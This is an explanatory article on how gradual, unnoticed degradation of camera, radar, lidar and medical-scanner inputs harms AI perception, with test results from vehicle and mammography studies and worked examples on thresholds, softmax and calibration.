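# Undetected degradation of AI perception inputs, and the tests that can reveal it

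## What counts as undetected degradation

A perception system combines sensors and learned models to turn raw signals into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". Cars use perception systems for automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, two of the advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) that leave a human responsible for driving. Hospitals use them to read scans. The quality of the input data limits how well such a system can perform, and that quality can fall when lenses get dirty, mounts shift, electronics age or fog sets in. This is called input degradation. It becomes undetected degradation when it harms performance and neither the system nor its operator detects it.

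Many cars, for example, have forward-facing cameras inside the cabin, near the rear-view mirror, and over months a thin film can form on the inside of the windscreen in front of them. In CBS News' *Experts*, a report on clouded windscreens, the polymer chemist Marc Hillmyer attributed the film to chemicals evaporating from the dashboard, and a car owner described repeatedly wiping it off in the first year, only for it to return. Drivers can see the film in front of the steering wheel, but nobody looks at the patch in front of the camera because it is behind a plastic cover.

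Haze on the inside of the windshield takes some effort to find. Under Tesla's *Clear Forward Camera View (Precision Cleaning Of Inboard Windshield) (RoW)* (2025), a service procedure for cars outside North America, a technician works indoors and shines a torch on the camera area of the glass to look for haze. If this check is inconclusive, the technician judges by eye whether the live camera preview on the touchscreen is blurry. Cleaning the glass requires removing the camera cover, the mirror and the glare shield.

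### From the scene to the decision

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at dusk in front of a car with such a film. Light from the pedestrian first crosses the air, where weather can distort it. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey on cameras at railway crossings, reports that fog and haze reduce contrast, make edges harder to recognise, put halos around bright lamps, and scatter light back towards the camera, which covers the picture with glare. A film on glass also scatters light, so it would probably affect the pictures in much the same way.

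Next comes the windscreen, which for this purpose is part of the camera. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, point out that for decades the industry accepted a windscreen if people could look through it without much trouble, and that suppliers test the glass alone, before it goes into a car. They argue that neither habit suits a camera. One measure of sharpness is the modulation transfer function (MTF), which gives the share of contrast that survives at each level of fine detail. If glass and camera were separable stages, their values would multiply:

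MTF(system) = MTF(windscreen) × MTF(camera)

Wolf and colleagues show mathematically that the contrast figures for a windscreen and a camera lens can't be multiplied to get the figure for the two together. Glass and lens form one joint optical system, and their errors combine in the light wave before contrast is measured. A good figure for the glass alone therefore doesn't guarantee a sharp picture in the finished car, so a supplier can't use it to certify the glass without knowing the camera. The paper only concerns glass as it leaves the factory and doesn't cover the added effect of film on the glass.

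In a camera, light passes through the lens and a mosaic of colour filters (the Bayer filter) to the image sensor, and an image signal processor turns the readings into a finished picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the faults of vehicle cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light), including faults in every part of the camera. Lenses crack, heat evaporates the lubricant in the focusing mechanism, a faulty filter gives false colours, pixels die, and the processor's software can corrupt the picture.

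The model receives only that picture, in which the pedestrian is now a slightly paler shape with softer edges. The model's score for "pedestrian" may stay below the detection threshold until the car is closer. If it does, the braking software meanwhile receives an empty list of detected objects, just as it would if the road were clear. Each stage passes on output in the correct format, so later stages can't detect the missing content by checking the format.

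Wolf and colleagues say it is hard to determine how much loss is too much for a learned model. Engineers would normally find the point at which the algorithm stops working and derive the tolerance for the glass from it. They lack such quantitative limits for neural networks, so they have no firm basis for setting the tolerance.

Possenti and colleagues distinguish the stages with three terms from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. In the windscreen case, the film is the fault, the washed-out pixel values are the error, and the missed pedestrian is the failure. Strictly, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts, and a camera behind a dirty windscreen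 isn't malfunctioning, because it accurately records the light that reaches it. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from equipment that works as built but not well enough for the conditions. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both kinds of problem. The distinction matters in practice because a self-test of the camera's electronics could pass every time while the film thickens.

### A dead sensor and a plausible one

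A dead camera is easy to detect because its frames stop arriving or arrive black, and a few lines of code can raise an alarm. A hazed camera is harder to detect because it still delivers frames on schedule, at the right size, with recognisable roads and cars in them. Possenti and colleagues report that earlier researchers had made the same distinction for lidar, sorting its failure modes into sudden failures and slow degradation. A lidar with a weakening laser still returns a point cloud, but its range is shorter.

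Gradual degradation is harder to detect because each day's image is almost identical to the last. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025) defines sensor degradation as a gradual decline over time from the expected output, and covers only permanent and semi-permanent damage that accumulates. Input degradation is a broader term that also includes temporary conditions, such as ten minutes of fog. Testing before sale isn't enough to rule out either kind. In *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, Fleck, May and colleagues (2021) observed that manufacturers test the robustness of sensors on their own, but that the combined effect of an ageing sensor and the AI processing behind it remained a gap in validation.

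### Four states

Engineers who build industrial shutdown systems classify failures by whether they are dangerous and whether they are detected. Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, list the four resulting classes: dangerous detected, dangerous undetected, safe detected and safe undetected. For perception, it is convenient to add a healthy state and merge the two detected classes, since a warning gives someone the chance to act in either case.

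| State | The camera behind the windscreen | Nearest class in Rausand |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Clean glass, sharp pictures | None |
| Degraded and reported | Film on the glass, and the car displays an alert | Dangerous detected or safe detected |
| Degraded, unreported, harmless | Thin film, no alert, the model still finds every pedestrian in time | Safe undetected |
| Degraded, unreported, harmful | Film and low sun, no alert, the model finds a pedestrian late or not at all | Dangerous undetected |

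Only the last row counts as undetected degradation. The reported state exists in practice. A related cleaning procedure from Tesla (2024) has separate steps for cars that show a "camera FOV residue alert" (FOV is field of view) and cars that don't.

Whether a film is harmful depends on light, speed and distance as well as on the film itself. The car owner in the CBS News report complained about his clouded windscreen when he drove into the sun, and a camera may well pass from one row of the table to the next at a bend in the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of components that monitor perception models, cites work in which an obstacle detector's errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. It also warns against treating every unusual input as dangerous or every familiar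 one as safe. A monitor that reacts to any smudge will mostly report smudges that don't matter. But a film that is harmless in May could hide someone in November, so ignoring harmless films would mean losing a possible early warning.

### Ground truth

Sorting a real car into one of these rows requires knowing what was actually there. Ground truth is the correct answer, obtained independently and used to score an output. In development, people usually produce it by marking every pedestrian in recorded images by hand. Nobody does this on the road. The car's only information about the street comes from the same sensors that may be degraded, and if it had a reliable second source for where the pedestrians were, it would use that source for driving.

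Ground truth is occasionally available. A driver who brakes for someone the system missed provides a correction, but it is useful only if somebody records the event and recognises it as a miss. A biopsy may show weeks later whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but patients whose scans raised no suspicion rarely have biopsies, so missed tumours are the least likely to be discovered. A second sensor helps, but it can also be wrong, sometimes for the same reason as the first.

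The condition of the sensor is a separate fact, and often an easier one to establish. The technician with the torch learns whether the glass is hazed, but nothing about pedestrians. Researchers can also know the condition by causing the damage themselves. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity and label every frame with the fault it contains. The labels are reliable because the faults were added deliberately, but they don't show how closely an artificial haze resembles the film on the glass in a five-year-old car.

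### Sensitivity and specificity

With that kind of ground truth, one can measure a check's sensitivity, the share of degraded cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it passes. Neither figure means much alone, since a check that flags every case has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

Suppose 100 cars in a fleet of 10,000 have hazed glass. A check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the hazed cars and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Of the 585 cars called in for cleaning, only about 15% need it. When degradation is this rare, even 95% specificity produces mostly false alarms, and owners may ignore an alert after two unnecessary trips to a workshop.

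The engineering literature has a close relative of sensitivity. Rausand gives diagnostic coverage as the rate of dangerous failures that the equipment's automatic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = Σλ(DD) / Σλ(D)

Here λ is a failure rate, DD stands for dangerous detected, and D stands for dangerous. One can read the ratio as the probability that such a test catches a dangerous failure when one occurs. The denominator includes undetected failures, so an operator can't obtain it by counting alarms.

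### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" has two common but unrelated uses in this field. Sensor calibration means knowing and correcting a sensor's position, angle and response. If a camera has turned by one degree on its mount and the software doesn't correct for it, the picture can still be sharp, but everything 40 metres ahead appears about 70 centimetres to one side of where it is. That is enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane.

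Confidence calibration is the match between a model's confidence in its outputs and how often those outputs are right. Of all the detections marked 90%, for example, nine in ten should be correct. Neural networks' scores often fail this test. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual final step, softmax, merely rescales the outputs so that they add up to one and tends to give overconfident results. Even good confidence calibration would be a limited safeguard against haze, because engineers establish it on a particular set of pictures and it may not hold for worse ones. In addition, a pedestrian the model fails to detect has no confidence score to check.

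### The comparison with glaucoma

People can lose sight without noticing, too. Glaucoma, a group of diseases that damage the optic nerve, usually affects side vision first. According to the US National Eye Institute, it rarely causes symptoms at the start, and half of the people who have it don't know. *Risk factors for previously undiagnosed primary open-angle glaucoma* reports that in surveys in developed Western countries, at least half of cases had no earlier diagnosis. In two Japanese population studies cited in *Beyond the clinic*, the share was over 80%.

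In *How Does Glaucoma Look?* (2013), Crabb, Smith and colleagues showed 50 people with diagnosed glaucoma in both eyes six versions of the same outdoor scene and asked them to choose the one closest to their own experience. Nobody chose the black tunnel or the black patches familiar from health leaflets. Just over half chose blurred patches, and 13 people (26%) chose the unaltered original. Those 13 saw nothing wrong, even though they had been told about their condition and had measurable losses on a visual field test. They tended to have milder damage, though some patients with similar damage gave quite different answers. The sample was small and came from one hospital trust, so the 26% may not hold for glaucoma patients in general.

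Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, propose that when a blind area has working vision all around it, the missing part of the scene is simply absent and its surroundings close over the gap. For example, a strong magnifying spectacle lens creates a ring-shaped blind zone that an eye test can measure, but a photograph taken through the same lens shows no ring. A viewer has to notice that parts of a doorway and posters in the scene are missing. Having two eyes can also hide a loss. *Examining visual fields* (Broadway and Kyari, 2019) explains that defects that don't overlap go unnoticed when both eyes are open. Similarly, a weak sensor can go unnoticed in a car that combines several.

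What carries over to machines is the logic of silence. If a system has raised no alarm, the odds that it is degraded change by a factor that depends only on how good the alarm is:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

In the invented fleet, where 1% of cars had hazed glass, the probability that a car has hazed glass falls to about 0.1% when the 90% check raises no alarm. If the check caught only one hazed windscreen in ten, the probability would fall only to 0.95%. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of health when the complaint mechanism is insensitive or nobody has measured its sensitivity. That is why eye doctors don't wait for complaints. The National Eye Institute advises people at higher risk to have a full examination every one to two years. Rausand describes an industrial counterpart, the proof test, which is meant to reveal undetected faults.

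An examination can detect a problem only if it includes a test that reveals it. *Diagnosing glaucoma in primary eye care and the role of Artificial Intelligence* cites a study from Victoria, Australia, in which 66% of people with undiagnosed glaucoma had seen an optometrist within the past year, but 97% had not had a visual field test.

Beyond that, the comparison is only an analogy. The glaucoma research does not show that a neural network fills in gaps the way a visual system may. Glaucoma destroys nerve tissue permanently, whereas a technician can wipe a windscreen. Other people can also look at exactly what a camera delivers, as Tesla's technicians do with the preview screen, but they cannot do this with a patient's vision. The economics do not transfer either. *Diagnosing glaucoma in primary eye care and the role of Artificial Intelligence* describes universal glaucoma screening as not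 cost-effective in Western countries, a judgement that depends on how common the disease is and what the tests cost. Both figures would be different for cameras behind windscreens, and someone would have to measure them.

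## How sensor and image quality decline, and what it does to perception

Film on a windscreen is one of many things that can degrade a sensor's data. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute report for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sorts them by where they sit on the signal's path. Some are in the air between the sensor and the object, some settle on the surface in front of the sensor, like mud, and some are faults in the sensor or its cover, like scratches or a crooked mount. The same obstacle can affect two sensors very differently if they use different wavelengths. Radar at 24 or 76.5 gigahertz (GHz) passes through a plastic panel that blocks all visible light, so carmakers can hide radars behind bumpers.

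### Weather and glare

Rain, snow and fog lower the contrast of camera images. Raindrops also reflect a lidar's light, adding false points to its point cloud and removing real ones. Water weakens radar echoes too. An industry expert told the Virginia Tech team that water smeared across a bumper at speed does more harm than droplets on a parked car. Sunlight shining straight into a camera saturates the pixels, leaving no contrast between a pedestrian and the background. NHTSA has investigated Tesla crashes in glare and airborne dust. These conditions are all temporary, so an inspection the next morning would find nothing wrong.

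The US motoring organisation AAA ran an early public test of simulated rain for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). Testers drove four 2020-model crossovers along a dry, closed road while a nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen and the wipers ran. The spray wet only the glass in front of the camera, so the radar stayed dry and the air ahead was clear. At 45 mph (72 km/h), with the driver barely touching the wheel, the cars crossed a lane marking in 69% of the wet runs. When they approached a stationary dummy car, they hit it in 17% of the wet runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

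These percentages come from at most four runs per car and condition, and lane keeping wasn't perfect in the dry either. The Toyota RAV4 left the lane in one of its four dry runs and two of its four wet ones. The Volkswagen Tiguan left it in all four wet runs. AAA also stamped spots on the windscreens to imitate insects and dirt. This barely changed lane keeping, and no car hit the target. The difference may be that spots leave clear glass between them, while running water distorts the whole view. The cars are now six years old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

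### Dirt, damage and repairs

Dirt on a camera's window hides part of the view or blurs it, and dirt on a lidar's window removes points from the lidar's data. AAA expected dirt to affect radar less because radar usually sits behind a plastic cover. But grime can collect between the bumper and the radar, where the owner can't see or easily clean it. The Virginia Tech team photographed worn parts, including a slightly crooked radar with insects stuck to it.

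Stone chips and scratches scatter light, which reduces contrast in a camera image and weakens a lidar pulse on its way out and again on its way back. Tree sap lets most of the light through but bends it, which distorts shapes.

A repair can make a car look better while degrading what its sensors receive. A bumper that has been filled, sanded and painted may look new, but body filler contains talc, which soaks up water if it isn't painted over, and water absorbs radar. Some repairs also include an aluminium mesh. Radio waves typically can't get through holes smaller than their wavelength, which is 12.5 millimetres at 24 GHz and 3.9 millimetres at 77 GHz. The Virginia Tech team's mesh had holes of 3 to 4 millimetres, so it should interfere more with 24 GHz radar. Even an undamaged replacement part can degrade the signal. An aftermarket bumper, 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thicker than the carmaker's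 own, reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by one decibel, or about a fifth. Replacement windscreens can cause a similar problem for cameras when the glass has a coating that the camera's designers didn't allow for.

People can also block a sensor on purpose, with tape, paint or a sticker. This changes the data just as an accidental blockage would, but the person chooses where and when it happens. The Virginia Tech team didn't study deliberate blocking, but its first round of trials included duct tape, foil tape and packing tape. On one short-range radar, duct tape changed the readings less than body filler did (0.20 against 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no difference from an untreated panel). A strip of duct tape that would block a camera's view may therefore have little effect on a radar.

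### Misalignment and ageing

The Virginia Tech team tested the effect of camera misalignment by moving a camera from one saloon to another of similar size. The second car's windscreen had a slightly different slope, so the camera was misaimed by a few degrees and mounted a few centimetres from its correct height. As the car weaved towards a parked vehicle, the camera's estimate of the vehicle's position was off by a few metres, with the largest error at long range. The camera also detected the vehicle later than before.

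A minor collision, a new windscreen, a suspension repair or a change of tyre size can shift a sensor's aim. Bumpers and brackets also sag with age. According to repair guidance cited in the study, a car sometimes gives no alert in such cases, because the sensor still works and only its calibration is wrong. When a radar's aim shifts, so does its field of view, and a car ahead may drop out of it or appear in the wrong lane.

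Electronics also age as contacts corrode and sensing elements wear and lose precision. One supplier's data sheet lists a life of 10,000 hours or ten years for some long-range radars, while the average light vehicle in the United States was 12.1 years old in 2021. Fleck and colleagues point out that each vehicle's exposure to the environment is different, which makes its later behaviour unpredictable. Testing one ten-year-old car therefore can't establish how another of the same model will perform.

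### How Virginia Tech degraded its sensors

Published measurements of these effects were scarce, so the Virginia Tech team set out to make damage that it could repeat. It gathered worn parts from repair shops and scrapyards, then imitated the damage on removable panels that sat in front of a sensor like a filter. The panels were clear acrylic for cameras and lidars and corrugated polyethylene for radars. In a first round, the researchers tried extreme versions of many treatments against stationary targets. They kept ten treatments, five optical and five for radar, that changed the data strongly and in different ways. They then made each in several strengths, such as these:

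| Treatment | Sensor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandblasting, to imitate pits and scratches | Camera, lidar | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
| Shellac | Camera, lidar | 3 coats | 6 coats | 12 coats |
| Film of vapour from plastic | Camera, lidar | 6 cm² of plastic | 29 cm² | 161 cm² |
| Blacktop sealant | Radar | 3.2 mm thick | 4.8 mm | 6.4 mm |
| Epoxy, plain or steel-reinforced | Radar | 1.6 mm thick | 3.2 mm | 4.8 mm |
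| Body filler over metal mesh | Radar | Just thinner than the mesh | Level with the mesh | 3.2 mm over the mesh |

The other treatments were clear silicone sealant, which imitates tree sap, window tint, and spruce needles.

The team found little variety among real damaged parts, so it went beyond those examples and chose to keep the treatments with strong effects. Its tests can therefore show what degradation can do to a car, but not how often cars on the road are in that condition.

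### Component tests

For the component tests, the researchers fixed four radars, four lidars and two cameras to a frame on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala. A second Impala was the target. Differential GPS on both cars, accurate to about 10 centimetres, supplied the ground truth. The sensor car either closed in on the moving target and then fell back, or weaved towards the parked target. The team ran both manoeuvres at low and high speed, with and without the panels, and evaluated only one of the two cameras.

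Sandblasting degraded the lidar data most visibly. With the target 13 metres away, the most expensive lidar received 2,050 points from it through clear air and 62 through the most heavily blasted panel. Their average strength fell from 24.1 to 4.9 on the sensor's scale. With the target at 20 metres, a cheaper solid-state lidar's point count fell from about 270 to about 150 behind the most lightly blasted panel.

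Smaller differences in point count are less reliable. At about 13 metres, the solid-state lidar returned 666 points in one undegraded snapshot and 495 in another. That gap is larger than the loss the study attributes to light or medium sealant, which left 428 and 454 points respectively.

The camera's results changed more abruptly. For most treatments, the greatest distance at which its built-in software detected the target didn't change, but behind shellac of any strength it never reported the target in three of the four test runs. The imitation windscreen film had much less effect. At its lowest strength, it shortened the range in the high-speed approach, but the camera still detected the target more than 100 metres away.

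The treatments changed the strength of the radars' echoes more than the reported positions. On a short-range 24 GHz radar, medium filler and mesh lowered the target's radar cross-section, or apparent size, from about −6 to −18 decibels relative to a square metre, which is a reduction by a factor of about 16. The researchers report this as a decrease of 82%, which doesn't match their own decibel values. They suggest that weaker echoes could delay detection. If so, a radar that was about to lose its target might still pass a check that only compared reported positions with true ones.

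More damage didn't always mean worse data. In one high-speed approach, the same radar tracked the target better behind the thickest filler and mesh than behind the thinner layers. The team guesses that the thick layer removed weak stray echoes and left the strong echoes, most of which came from the car. A monitor designed on the assumption that data gets steadily worse as a sensor degrades could give wrong results in such cases.

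The component tests were also easier than ordinary driving. The track was nearly empty, and for the lidars and some of the radars, the researchers used the GPS position to pick out the points that belonged to the target car, drawing a box 1.8 times its size around it. A car on the road has to find those points by itself, so the same loss of data would probably impair its perception more.

### Tests on complete cars

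Next, the Virginia Tech team put the panels on three production cars, each with a forward radar and a windscreen camera. In the braking tests, they covered only the radar and drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy car. The cars either issued a collision warning and braked, or did neither.

Vehicle 1 failed in 6 of the 14 degraded conditions it was tested in. The team skipped a fifteenth because milder versions of the same treatment had already kept the system from working. Vehicles 2 and 3 braked in all 15. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, worked on all three cars in every condition, perhaps because it has more time to find its target.

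The component results wouldn't have predicted this. Some treatments with a fairly small effect on the sensors' output kept Vehicle 1 from braking at all. The researchers suspect that its software relied more on echo strength than the other cars' software did. A supplier who tests only the radar could easily miss such a dependence.

The good results of Vehicles 2 and 3 have limits too. Their cameras were clean, so software that combined the two sensors still had one intact source, which it might not have in fog or winter road spray. The cars also drove slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 mph needs about four times the distance it needed in these tests. At that speed, a loss of range that was harmless in the tests could cause a crash.

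For lane keeping, the team covered the camera instead and drove Vehicles 1 and 3 at 35 mph (56 km/h) between a dashed yellow line on the left and a solid white one on the right. It compared the real lines with those displayed on the dashboard. Tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced Vehicle 1's detection of both lines, while the imitation windscreen film mostly affected its detection of the dashed one. Vehicle 3 was less affected, but shellac and heavy sandblasting still impaired its detection.

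These runs are weak evidence about any single treatment because the team drove each condition only once, and Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed line about 60% of the time even with no panel. Vehicle 3 also unexpectedly did better behind twelve coats of shellac than behind three or six, possibly because the thicker panel had fewer air bubbles.

### Which damage produced a warning

The study describes dashboard warnings only for the radar treatments:

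| Car | Radar treatments that stopped emergency braking | Warnings described |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | Blacktop sealant (medium, high), steel-reinforced epoxy (low, medium), filler and mesh (high), spruce needles (high) | One, with high steel-reinforced epoxy, after about 15 minutes |
| Vehicle 2 | None | None |
| Vehicle 3 | None | Yes, during the braking tests, with no treatment named |

Vehicle 1's warning came from a separate trial of whether the car could diagnose itself. The researchers fitted the thickest steel-reinforced epoxy panel and repeated the braking test. After about three runs, the dashboard showed that cruise control was unavailable and emergency braking was off, and a service lamp lit up. Removing the panel and restarting the car restored both systems. The study doesn't link a warning to any of the six conditions that had earlier stopped the car from braking. It also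 describes no warnings in the lane-keeping tests, although some of the camera panels left a car unable to find any lane line.

In interviews for the Virginia Tech study, several manufacturers said that a system switches itself off when a health check finds degraded performance. The study concludes that its tests on complete cars supported this claim, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking. That conclusion seems too strong, because a braking system that has switched itself off looks the same from outside as one that fails to detect the car ahead, and elsewhere the study describes Vehicle 1 as "completely unable to detect the vehicle". Even if the system had switched itself off, a driver would have had no braking assistance and no notice of this until the warning appeared.

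On this evidence, Vehicle 1 spent those minutes in the worst of the four states, harmful degradation with no report. Vehicle 3 reported a problem while it could still brake. Vehicle 2 braked every time without reporting a problem, so it may have had a monitor that tolerated the damage or no monitor that could detect it. The study tested only one car of each model, so it can't give a rate for any of these outcomes, but it shows that production cars can respond to the same panels in all three ways.

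### Changed software and acquisition shift

A software update can change the images a model receives even when the sensor stays the same. Hospitals offer the clearest evidence, because the scanner and the AI often come from different companies. Researchers call a change in how images are produced an acquisition shift. It can come from a new scanner, new processing software or, in pathology, a different way of staining tissue.

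Changes in scanner software are common. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 breast X-ray examinations in which scanners from one manufacturer, Hologic, had run at least nine software versions. The paper warns that different versions can change how a mammogram looks to a doctor or an AI tool.

A slightly sharper or darker picture might not seem dangerous if the model can still tell a tumour from healthy tissue. The trouble comes from the threshold. A screening model gives each examination a score, and the clinic recalls every woman whose score exceeds a fixed value. Suppose 10,000 women attend and 80 of them have cancer. Scores for healthy women average 30 and those for women with cancer average 55, both spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The clinic sets its threshold at 47. Then a software update moves every score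 by 5 points:

| | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found | Total recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 442 | 63 of 80 | 505 |
| All scores 5 points higher | 1,141 | 72 of 80 | 1,213 |
| All scores 5 points lower | 138 | 49 of 80 | 187 |

The share of healthy women recalled is

P(recall) = 1 − Φ((47 − 30 − shift) / 10)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold in screening has to sit far out on the slope of the healthy women's curve, or the clinic would recall nearly everybody. On that slope, a small move takes in or leaves out a large share of the people near the line. Here, a shift of 5 points more than doubles the recalls in one direction and cuts them by almost two-thirds in the other.

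None of this changes the usual measure of a model's quality, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, so it depends only on the ranking of the scores. It is 0.96 in all three rows of the example because the ranking never changes.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found this pattern in real mammograms. They trained a model to detect malignancy and used 3,221 examinations from Hologic scanners to set its threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity. On images from three other makes of scanner, the model maintained its AUC, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially.

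One of the study's measures, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), can hide such a shift. On images from IMS Giotto scanners in Hungary, the index was 0.295 with the old threshold and 0.651 after a correction, so the shift had clearly done harm. On Siemens images the two values were 0.599 and 0.594, and on GE images 0.644 and 0.640. The index hardly moved on those images because changes in sensitivity and specificity nearly cancelled out. A hospital with Siemens or GE scanners that monitored only the index would have missed the shift, even though it changed which women were recalled and which were wrongly reassured.

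The team also simulated a software update by sharpening images from the original scanner. The balance shifted suddenly and substantially, even though the scanner and patients were unchanged. A carmaker that changed its cameras' image processing could have the same problem, since object detectors also compare scores with thresholds.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, and the model found more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the distribution had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. Such a shift could come from the equipment or from a different mix of patients.

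A new site can set a threshold from its own past cases. Roschewitz and colleagues cite de Vries and others (2023) for this practice, a study of how different mammography systems affect AI in screening. But such a threshold is only good until the next update. Roschewitz and colleagues instead adjust the scores, matching the distribution from the new images to that from the reference images, so that a score at the 95th percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the 95th percentile on the old one. The clinic doesn't need to know which patients have cancer, and about 250 examinations were enough. The adjustment also reversed much of the loss in confidence calibration. The average calibration error was 0.13 on the reference images, 0.29 on an unfamiliar scanner and 0.14 after the adjustment.

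In the simulated update, the method used images from the previous two weeks, so the first week after the change still ran on the old adjustment. The method also can't help if the new images are so poor that the model ranks patients wrongly, because it doesn't change the ranking. It assumes that cancer is about as common among the new patients as among the old. If a clinic began to see more women with cancer, their higher scores would look like a scanner fault, and the correction would lower them.

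## Why a perception model does not report that it sees badly

The mammography model that Roschewitz and colleagues tested kept producing scores after the images changed, and nothing in the scores marked them as less reliable. Most learned models behave this way unless their designers give them a way to report poor input.

### Missed objects

If a pedestrian's score stays below the detection threshold, the braking software receives the same empty list of objects as it would on a clear road. An engineer could lower the threshold, but the car would then also brake for more shadows and reflections.

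Many detectors also have a "background" class for parts of the picture that contain nothing of interest. As fog hides a pedestrian, that part of the picture looks more like background, so the model's confidence that nothing is there can rise.

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey of add-on monitors, describes checks on a model's output as practical because they need no access to its inner layers or training data. But these checks are less reliable when a model is confidently wrong, as models tend to be on unfamiliar inputs. One monitor in the survey, built by Yatbaz and others for lidar detectors, is designed to detect missed objects from signals inside the network. Signals from earlier layers gave better error detection than those from the final layer, so some evidence of a missed object may be lost before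 the output.

### Softmax

A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class it knows, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Softmax divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all known classes, so the probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a classifier knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and scores an image 5, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these scores to 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Now suppose haze lowers every score by 4, to 1, −2 and −3. All three classes have less support than before, but the probabilities are the same because the common factor exp(−4) cancels out of the fraction, leaving only the differences between scores to affect the result.

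If haze halved the scores instead, the probability of a pedestrian would fall to 74%. Confidence can therefore fall with image quality, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will, or that it will fall far enough. The formula also has no output that means the picture is unreadable. The closest is an even split between the classes, but a sharp picture of someone pushing a bicycle could also split the probability between two of them. Adding a fourth class for unreadable pictures helps only if the model has been trained on examples of them.

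### What training rewards

During training, a classifier typically incurs a penalty of −ln(p) for each picture, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. On clean pictures that it nearly always gets right, it minimises the penalty by giving probabilities close to 100%. If the training set contains no hazed pictures, training includes no penalty for them, so the model's confidence in them is a by-product of what it learned from clean ones.

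Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, have a further problem. They can often guess the answer from the question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the picture entirely. The difference in their average penalties is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

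H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the picture V is known too. The difference, I, is the information the picture adds.

Suppose a training set pairs each picture with the question "Is the lane ahead clear?" and the answer is yes for 95% of the pictures. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average log loss of 0.20, against 0 for a model that reads every picture perfectly. If half the answers were yes, a model that ignored the picture could do no better than 0.69. A model therefore gains less from using the picture when the answer is more predictable, and on most roads the lane ahead is usually clear.

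Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so it never penalises a model for answering confidently when given one. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had been given the most likely picture for the question. However, they assume this behaviour in their mathematics, and their formula describes ideal models, so neither the assumption nor the formula shows how a particular trained model works.

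### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure of poor confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. In this invented example, a model classifies 1,000 pictures through clean glass and the same 1,000 through haze:

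| | Pictures | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, upper bin | 800 | 95% | 760 (95%) |
| Clean, lower bin | 200 | 75% | 150 (75%) |
| Hazed, upper bin | 600 | 95% | 330 (55%) |
| Hazed, lower bin | 400 | 75% | 120 (30%) |

The ECE is zero through clean glass and 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.42 through haze. Accuracy has fallen from 91% to 45%, but average confidence has fallen only from 91% to 87%. Someone who could see only the confidence figures would probably not notice a problem, so average confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy on unlabelled pictures.

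Models' uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift away from the training data, a finding that *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) credits to Ovadia and others (2019). The average calibration error of the mammography classifier in the previous section, for example, roughly doubled on an unfamiliar scanner.

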